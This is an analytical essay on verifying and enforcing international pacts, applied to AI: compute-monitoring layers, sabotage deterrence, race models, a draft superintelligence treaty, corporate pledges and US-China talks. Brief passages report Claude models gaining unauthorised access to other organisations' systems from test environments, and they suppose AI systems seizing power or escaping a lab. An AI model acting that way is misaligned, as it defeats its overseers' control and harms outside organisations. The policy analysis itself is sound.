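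A neutral inspector could ease the conflict by reporting only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and Iraq had good reason not to. Better satellites reduce the need to enter the country. Open societies have less to lose from inspection, since journalists have already published much of what an inspector would see.

### Uranium, germs and computer chips

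Enriched uranium is among the easier things to monitor. States make it slowly, in a few large plants that are hard to disguise and need not contain other military secrets. Turning it into a weapon takes less space and time, and the work can resemble ordinary explosives testing at a military base. According to Coe and Vaynman, this difference is why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran required thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases, an omission critics saw as a loophole. Easy access to the bases could have given the United States targets for an attack, and Iran would probably have refused it.

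Dangerous germs are much harder to monitor. They multiply, so there is no useful equivalent of a significant quantity, and a sample too small to see can become a large stock within days. Thousands of hospitals, universities and companies have legitimate reasons to keep and grow them, so a weapons programme can pass for civilian research, as the Soviet one did. Inspectors would need to know what the staff intended as well as what they stored, and might learn valuable commercial secrets while finding out. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones.

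Large computing clusters fall in between. Developers of the most advanced AI models use thousands of specialised chips for months, and only a few companies can make such chips. But the same chips can run a chatbot, design a drug or train a forbidden model, and they look the same from outside in each case. Inspectors are much more likely to catch someone training a forbidden model than to find every copy afterwards, because finished models are easy to copy.

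### How could governments check on AI?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check both that a developer's declared computing matches its description and that nobody is doing a large amount of undeclared computing elsewhere. The paper proposes six fairly independent layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses.

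| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but the full system needs research |
| Network taps | Separate devices check the data passing between chips against the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and new equipment |
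| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each government spies on the others | Already in use |

The methods that are ready depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work. A project with a few loyal staff might produce no whistleblower. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the layers that rely on equipment until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper, which has not been peer reviewed, covers only large-scale computing. They add that inspectors might confirm that a company obeyed a technical rule without knowing whether the rule makes anyone safer. Verification could also expose sensitive information or concentrate power among those who run it.

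Inspectors could also visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this could begin immediately if governments allowed it, while most other methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres, because these may be hard to find and developers may learn to train one system across many small sites.

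Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check parts of it, for instance by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The aim is to show that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden project. For example, 10,000 chips provide about 88 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of these, about 4.4 million remain, which is too few for a forbidden project that needs 6 million. But if better algorithms cut that requirement to 3 million, the remaining chip-hours would be enough. Limits on computing would therefore have to tighten as algorithms improved, and inspections would have to become more thorough.

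Transparency and security are likely to conflict severely in AI, because a data centre may contain a company's most valuable models as well as military work. Both papers therefore favour devices that would check compliance without revealing code or data, much like the missile sensor of 1987. Any AI treaty from the 2026 talks would have to do without most of these devices at first, so governments would need to let in human inspectors or accept more uncertainty.

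### Sanctions and lost benefits

Detecting a violation does little good if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. This is partly true. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019.

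Trade sanctions are a fairly credible threat because governments can impose them without risking their soldiers. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that about a third of the cases they studied were at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and judged only five to be real successes. Both counts may understate the power of sanctions, since a government that gives in to the threat may never face them.

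Sanctions hurt exporters in the countries that impose them and, much more heavily, ordinary people in the target country, as in Iraq in the 1990s. Countries that keep trading with the target may profit. Sanctions are also slow. North Korea tested five more nuclear bombs after the Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006. Sanctions rarely cause a war directly, but they can make a desperate government more willing to start one. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after the United States cut off its oil.

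Parties can also punish by withdrawing a benefit that the pact provides. After India's 1974 test, the main nuclear exporters formed a group to restrict sales of nuclear technology. In 2008 they exempted India from one of their most important rules, although it had kept its bombs. By then they wanted India's business and friendship more than they wanted to keep punishing it. This temptation to forgive makes threats of long punishment hard to believe.

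Something similar might work for AI while a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. The United States already restricts their export to more than a dozen countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers used the chips, sellers might not need such sweeping bans. Countries that complied would then gain access to chips and could lose that access if they cheated. Cutting off supplies would cost the sellers revenue but carries less risk of war than an attack. Its main weakness is that the chips a country already has would keep working, so a cutoff would do little to stop a project that was nearly finished.

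### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The military threat against Iran was clearly credible. But Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States had abandoned the 2015 agreement with Iran in 2018, so this was hardly a case of members punishing a breach of rules they had all accepted.

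The strikes also ended most inspections. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, but the IAEA withdrew them all by the end of June. In September Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume the work, as IAEA (2025) announced. Iran then admitted inspectors to almost all the facilities the strikes had not hit, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, but not to the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026. By November the only recent inspections were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

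The greatest uncertainty concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors can no longer locate it. If all of it is at 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency used to aim to detect a diversion of such material within one month, but it has now been unable to check for about 17 months. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attack prevented them, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly notes that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

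The best argument for the strikes is that they removed much of Iran's known capacity to enrich more uranium. But they also left other governments knowing far less about what remained, and they may have given Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb in secret. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 may have had the same effect. Research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq began a secret and more determined weapons programme afterwards.

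Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Whether or not this is true, military action has twice followed the agency's findings, so other governments may now see inspections as a step towards being bombed. The United States has also offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. Whistleblower programmes could create the same problem if a rival government pays the rewards.

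The threat of a military strike is also least credible against the states that could do the most damage. Nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since it tested a weapon. A strike on a nuclear power could start the nuclear war that arms control is supposed to prevent. The United States and China, the countries leading in AI, both have nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people nevertheless think that the threat of attack could restrain an AI race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a dash for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and bomb its data centres if nothing else worked. States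 that expected this would see nothing to gain by trying. The paper argues that the major powers are already roughly in this position, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage.

This form of enforcement needs no treaty and very little trust. The threat is also more credible than most, because a state that expected to fall permanently under a rival's power would have a strong reason to act, and a cyberattack costs much less than a war. A successful attack might also protect other countries even if they contributed nothing. But the attacker would risk retaliation against its own data centres, or worse.

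It is much less clear when a state should attack. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that states may not be able to observe one another's progress reliably enough for this. An important advance might be an idea in a researcher's notebook rather than a new building. If the warning signs had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly suggesting a dash for dominance, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within 20 years. Covert sabotage creates another problem, because a government that does not know it has been punished, or why, will not learn what to stop doing.

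Attacking on such uncertain signs would closely resemble what Hobbes called anticipation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to reduce the danger by making clear in advance how rivals would escalate and by building data centres far from cities. These steps would probably help, but a nuclear power might still treat the bombing of its most important technology project as more than a limited penalty.

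The threat of sabotage also makes inspection harder. Governments that expect attacks have reason to hide or scatter their computers and to refuse inspectors who might show a rival where to strike. A separate promise not to attack sites that are open to inspection might help. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January, even through several military crises. But neither country inspects the other's facilities or can be sure that the other's list is complete.

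## Are governments and companies binding themselves on artificial intelligence?

People are now trying to make a pact on AI. In 2026 the leading American developers promised to adopt safety controls, and the United States and China began talks on the risks. These promises don't limit how capable AI may become, even though several heads of AI companies say their industry could cause a catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI systems, has suggested he joined the race because he believes it would go on without him.

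### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman offer a simple model of this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

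A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of winning safely. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the rival. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake if

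s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Extra teams add to the danger because the two most capable are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Information can also add to the danger. If two such teams know neither team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. Teams that can see they are nearly level take far fewer precautions, and close races are the most common kind in this model.

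This suggests that transparency without an agreement could backfire, since a government that learned its rival was close behind might cut corners. Under a pact, inspectors would instead check that both sides were keeping to a limit. The model doesn't include such a limit because its teams can't make agreements. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, whereas some may make up for the delay by making a product more reliable. The percentages therefore illustrate why a developer with a narrow lead might take risks it would rather avoid, but they aren't forecasts.

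### Is it in anyone's interest to race?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a powerful country should try to develop AGI before anyone else does, avoid rules that slow its own developers, and try to slow its competitors. The argument for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate the world, that a country's security depends on who wins, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. The paper represents the resulting choice as a prisoner's dilemma.

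They first accept these assumptions for the sake of argument but reply that racing is dangerous even for the winner. AI systems might pursue goals of their own and seize power, or a small group might use obedient systems to do so. A rival that expected to lose might start a preventive war. Rapid changes might weaken one institution after another until society broke down. People might also hand over so many decisions to machines that they gradually lost control. Each outcome could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm.

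These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If, for illustration, each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. If slower development cut each chance to 3 per cent, the total would fall to about 14 per cent. The difference between the two totals is what matters for the decision, because some of the danger would remain even if nobody raced.

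Supporters of racing reply that researchers need more capable systems to learn how to control them, so slower development would also slow work on safety. This is partly right, because a safety method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. But researchers also need time to study each system before the next one replaces it, and racing shortens that time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing might be justified if the other side were certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible, and argue that a country can influence its rival through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. In 2025 they also thought that no race to AGI had started, which has become harder to maintain. In November 2026, President Trump said that the United States was first in AI and China second, adding, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit,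 signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI.) This would give a Chinese official good reason to doubt American restraint, although Trump also said that the two countries could work together on safeguards.

### A proposed treaty against superintelligence

The most complete proposal for a pact on AI is a full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They think this could take decades. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a similar prohibition.

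The treaty's main limits would apply to training, the process that produces a new AI model. The treaty would measure each training run by its total number of arithmetic operations.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow for a new model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. People could still use AI models that already existed.

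To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and gather them in monitored buildings. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster could therefore easily break the monitoring rule but would need years to train a forbidden model. A hundred such clusters working together could train one in about two weeks.

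The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and research that could make the chips harder to monitor. Interviews and protected whistleblowers would help inspectors find violations.

The United States and China would join the coalition first and form its executive council, which could later admit other powerful countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to include every country. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join could lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and then face sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to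 build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues propose to reach the full agreement in stages. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, but tamper-resistant features in the chips could later replace some inspections and allow a wider range of uses.

### Would the treaty work?

As written, this proposal does well on the three requirements for a successful pact. It aims to bind everyone who could cause the disaster, includes ways to detect a breach, and would last until the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge new methods of developing AI could make it less effective.

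The limits on computing would be the first to weaken as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after about two years a permitted training run could produce a model that would take ten times as much computing today. The treaty therefore has to restrict research as well as chips. But research is harder to monitor, and many ideas that could improve a forbidden model could also improve a permitted one. Democracies might also struggle to reconcile restrictions on research with academic freedom.

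A weakness of the executive council is that nobody above the United States and China could decide who was right if one accused the other of cheating. The treaty would have to be self-enforcing between them. For smaller countries, it would work more like enforcement from above by two powers they did not choose. France or India might see this as an attempt by the leaders in AI to keep everyone else behind, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives a few states a special position and almost every country has joined it.

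Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the American government would have to give up its lead in AI. They also list the loss of beneficial technology, costs to industry and financial markets, possible leaks of sensitive information, and some risk that authoritarian governments would exploit the controls. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable. Many readers would agree but doubt that the risk is that high. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is alarming, but most respondents put the chance lower. A government that put it at 1 per cent might prefer lighter rules that preserved more of the medical and economic benefits.

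Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. A few politicians want something like it. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

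### What companies have promised

Without a treaty, restraint depends partly on the developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

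This is close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts, since the leading team can be more careful when it is further ahead. The change is also reasonable if a lone pause would let a less careful company take the lead. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and it has the most to lose when its lead is narrow. Anthropic's old pledge could not survive that pressure because its competitors had promised nothing in return.

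In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, echoed the title of a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

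Outside evaluators could be useful, and a company can admit them without waiting for anyone else. Slowing down requires a pact, and agreeing with a general call to slow down does not commit a company to anything. An agreement between competitors to develop their products more slowly might also break American antitrust law unless the government approved it. Trump has shown little interest in approving one. He supports continued development and says the United States cannot let China take the lead, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

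On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a milder agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and a board committee should oversee all three.

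The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But according to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

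Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The White House's statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Sputnik quote, gives these deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. The companies will also announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls, including controls to stop their models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.
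- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards in place. They "will aim" for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

Dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The auditor's quality is harder to judge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common auditor chosen by the government or a single method of testing. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client. The auditors are also due to start before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against.

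The accord covers only six American companies. No Chinese developer has signed it, and a new American company could ignore it. It has no fixed term and no penalty for leaving. A company that falsely told customers it ran certain controls might face a deception complaint under ordinary consumer law, but it could avoid this by announcing that it had dropped them. The government body responsible for the accord also has a conflicting aim. Trump created it in October under Jay Clayton, the head of US intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

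The controls could still prevent serious accidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. Better monitoring might have caught these incidents sooner. But a company can adopt every layer in the accord without delaying a more powerful model. The accord is therefore mostly a set of safety practices, with very little of the restraint that a pact on dangerous AI would need.

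### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have also started to talk. At a meeting in Washington in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up what the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was due to meet by November. The two leaders also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

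Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later.

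All of the understandings below cover only the United States and China, and neither government has announced how long any of them will last.

| Understanding | Public record | How the other side would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Official announcements in September | Meetings would stop |
| Warnings about serious incidents | White House announcement in September | It would have to learn of the incident some other way |
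| Keeping AI under human control | Xi's words in the Chinese account of 19 November | No method announced |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview of 20 November | No method announced |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference of 20 November | There is no rule to break yet |

The dialogue and the warning channel are modest, but they could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, for example, an early call might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. A warning channel can work even between rivals, because both would lose from a war neither intended, but it does nothing to prevent such an escape.

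The understanding on military decisions looks more substantial. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described a narrower rule in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picked its own target during a battle would break the first rule but probably not the narrower one.

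VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes only Xi's general remark that AI should always remain under human control, which could be interpreted in many ways. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower but clearer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts.

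Even a written rule would be hard to check, because a weapon that waits for a human decision may look the same from outside as one that does not. A human may also be present without deciding much. An officer who has to approve 600 targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each, and will probably accept most of what the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands. He also said that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. Waiting for a person takes time, so each side has a reason to cheat if it thinks the other will.

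Trump announced the "joint guardrails" after returning to Washington. KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Two months earlier he had been resisting guardrails, but he now said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". His public statements have changed, but they do not yet restrict either country.

### Chip controls in the same week

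While Trump and Xi discussed cooperation, the United States made it harder for China to get advanced AI chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain chips and servers, including those Chinese customers rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. One of the new American chip restrictions took effect on the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump said the next day that he wanted to sell China only older chips.

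One argument for the controls is that a larger American lead would leave more time for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports this, but only if the leader uses its advantage to be more careful. The controls could also give the United States something to offer China in return for accepting inspections. So far, American officials have presented the lead as valuable in itself. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use.

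The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop a domestic supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Trump said, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose depends on tracking chips from a small number of factories. If China built a separate supply, the United States would know less about how many chips China had, and a later pact would be harder to verify.

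Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the United States and China to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. China has little reason to accept permanent second place in exchange for safety. An agreement on accidents or military decisions could avoid this problem because it need not settle who leads, but a limit on advanced AI could not avoid it, since the limit would have to specify who may train which systems and with which chips.

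Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call "strategic stability". China's foreign ministry gave no timetable for the plan. Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at December's G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least put the understanding on military decisions in writing.

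## Could any pact last as long as the danger?

The United States and China could agree on strict limits for AI, keep them for twenty years, and still face a catastrophe if the pact then collapsed. A pact may have to outlast every government that signed it, and over that time even a very small yearly risk of collapse adds up.

### How a small risk adds up

Suppose the pact has a probability p of breaking down with fatal results each year. If p is constant and the years are independent, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)ᵗ.

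| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the real risk. The yearly risk depends on how likely the pact is to collapse and how likely a collapse is to lead to catastrophe before the parties can restore it. If a pact has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and one collapse in twenty leads to catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent. The parties can therefore also reduce the risk by making a collapse less dangerous, for example by dismantling factories that would take years to rebuild.

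Any constant risk of destruction, however small, makes destruction certain eventually, but humanity could survive indefinitely if the risk fell fast enough. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81 per cent. The first century is about as dangerous as it would be under a constant yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, but the risks for all the centuries add up to only 20 per cent.

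The risk has to fall fast enough, though. If it were 10 per cent in the first century, 5 per cent in the second, 3.3 per cent in the third and so on (10 per cent divided by the number of the century), the sum of these risks would grow without limit. The chance of survival would be about 59 per cent after a hundred centuries and would keep falling towards zero.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk makes long-term survival more likely than the average risk would suggest. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 45 per cent. Using the average of the two rates would give less than 1 per cent. Long-term survival depends mainly on whether people can reach a very low risk.

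### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes "existential security" as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", as quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. Ord compares the total risk to a budget that humanity can never replenish and has to spread over all future generations.

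Ord calculates that if humanity cut the risk of existential catastrophe to 1 per cent a century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If it instead kept reducing the risk from that level by a tenth every century, it would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

According to Ord, this need not take more effort every century, because better institutions and a better understanding of the risks would also help later generations. Humanity might also run out of dangerous things to invent, which would help a great deal. But the argument about institutions assumes that they survive, which is what a pact has to achieve.

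According to the forum post, the risk need not keep falling for ever if the future has an end. If humanity had a trillion years before the last stars died, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 per cent. But nobody knows how to build an institution that reliable. A pact made this century is more likely to contribute to existential security by giving later generations time to replace it with something better.

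### A permanent danger or a dangerous passage?

How long a pact must last depends on the kind of risk. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with distinguishing two kinds. A state risk continues for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, so the total risk grows with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry gives advanced AI as perhaps the clearest example.

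Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk. A pact that discourages their use has to work for as long as the weapons exist, and a pact to abolish them would have to stop anyone from rebuilding them. If AI is a step risk, a pact has to last only until developers know how to build it safely. This difference matters because a pact with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, but only a 0.2 per cent chance of lasting 300.

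Waiting is also dangerous, because the state risks continue in the meantime. Suppose that advanced AI would carry a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if developers built it now, but would end every other danger if it went well. Suppose also that nuclear war poses a fatal risk of 0.1 per cent a year. If governments paused AI for fifty years and researchers halved its risk in that time, the chance of survival would rise from 80 to 86 per cent. If researchers cut the AI risk only to 17 per cent, the chance of survival would fall to 79 per cent. The assumption that AI would end every other danger favours haste, so the real disadvantage of waiting is probably smaller. But the example shows why a pause needs a research programme to go with it.

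According to the EA Forum entry, most existential risk comes from transitions, because human activity causes most of the risk and natural risks are typically state risks. But people also cause state risks, including nuclear arsenals, so this reasoning is incomplete. A transition can also leave a state risk behind. If developers built the first very powerful AI safely but anyone could later build a dangerous one, the world would still need a pact.

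Ord is more hopeful. He told Andy Fitch in an interview that he thinks of the present as a narrow ledge humanity has to walk along, rather than a cliff it can step back from. If he is right, a pact has to last only until the danger has passed. The parties would still have to agree on when that had happened, and a government losing patience would have a motive to say that it had.

### Ulysses and his successors

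The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster examined how people bind their future selves in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their ears and ignore his orders until they have sailed past. Elster calls this "precommitment", which means changing something in the outside world now to make a later choice more likely. A smoker precommits when he throws away his cigarettes and refuses to buy more, but not when he merely resolves to quit.

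Many writers have applied this idea to constitutions, which make it hard for a country to do things it might later regret. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who argued in the seventeenth century that a king's fundamental laws are his permanent decrees. Spinoza concluded that ministers obey the king when they refuse an order that breaks those laws, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied up.

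But by then Elster had come to doubt the comparison. Ulysses tied himself up, while the people who write a constitution mostly tie up others, including their political opponents and people not yet born. An individual also has a part that plans for the long term and can restrain the rest, but Elster thought no group in society has a similar claim to speak for everyone. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* adds that a people needs some rules before it can make a collective decision at all. This is a worse problem for humanity, which has no accepted way of deciding anything as a whole.

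Thomas Jefferson thought one generation had no right to bind the next, and proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years. Holmes (1988) replies in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* that constitutional rules can create freedom as well as limit it, much as rules of grammar make it possible to speak. This reply is especially strong for a pact against extinction, because people who never exist cannot govern themselves. It is weaker if the pact forbids something useful because its makers overestimated the danger.

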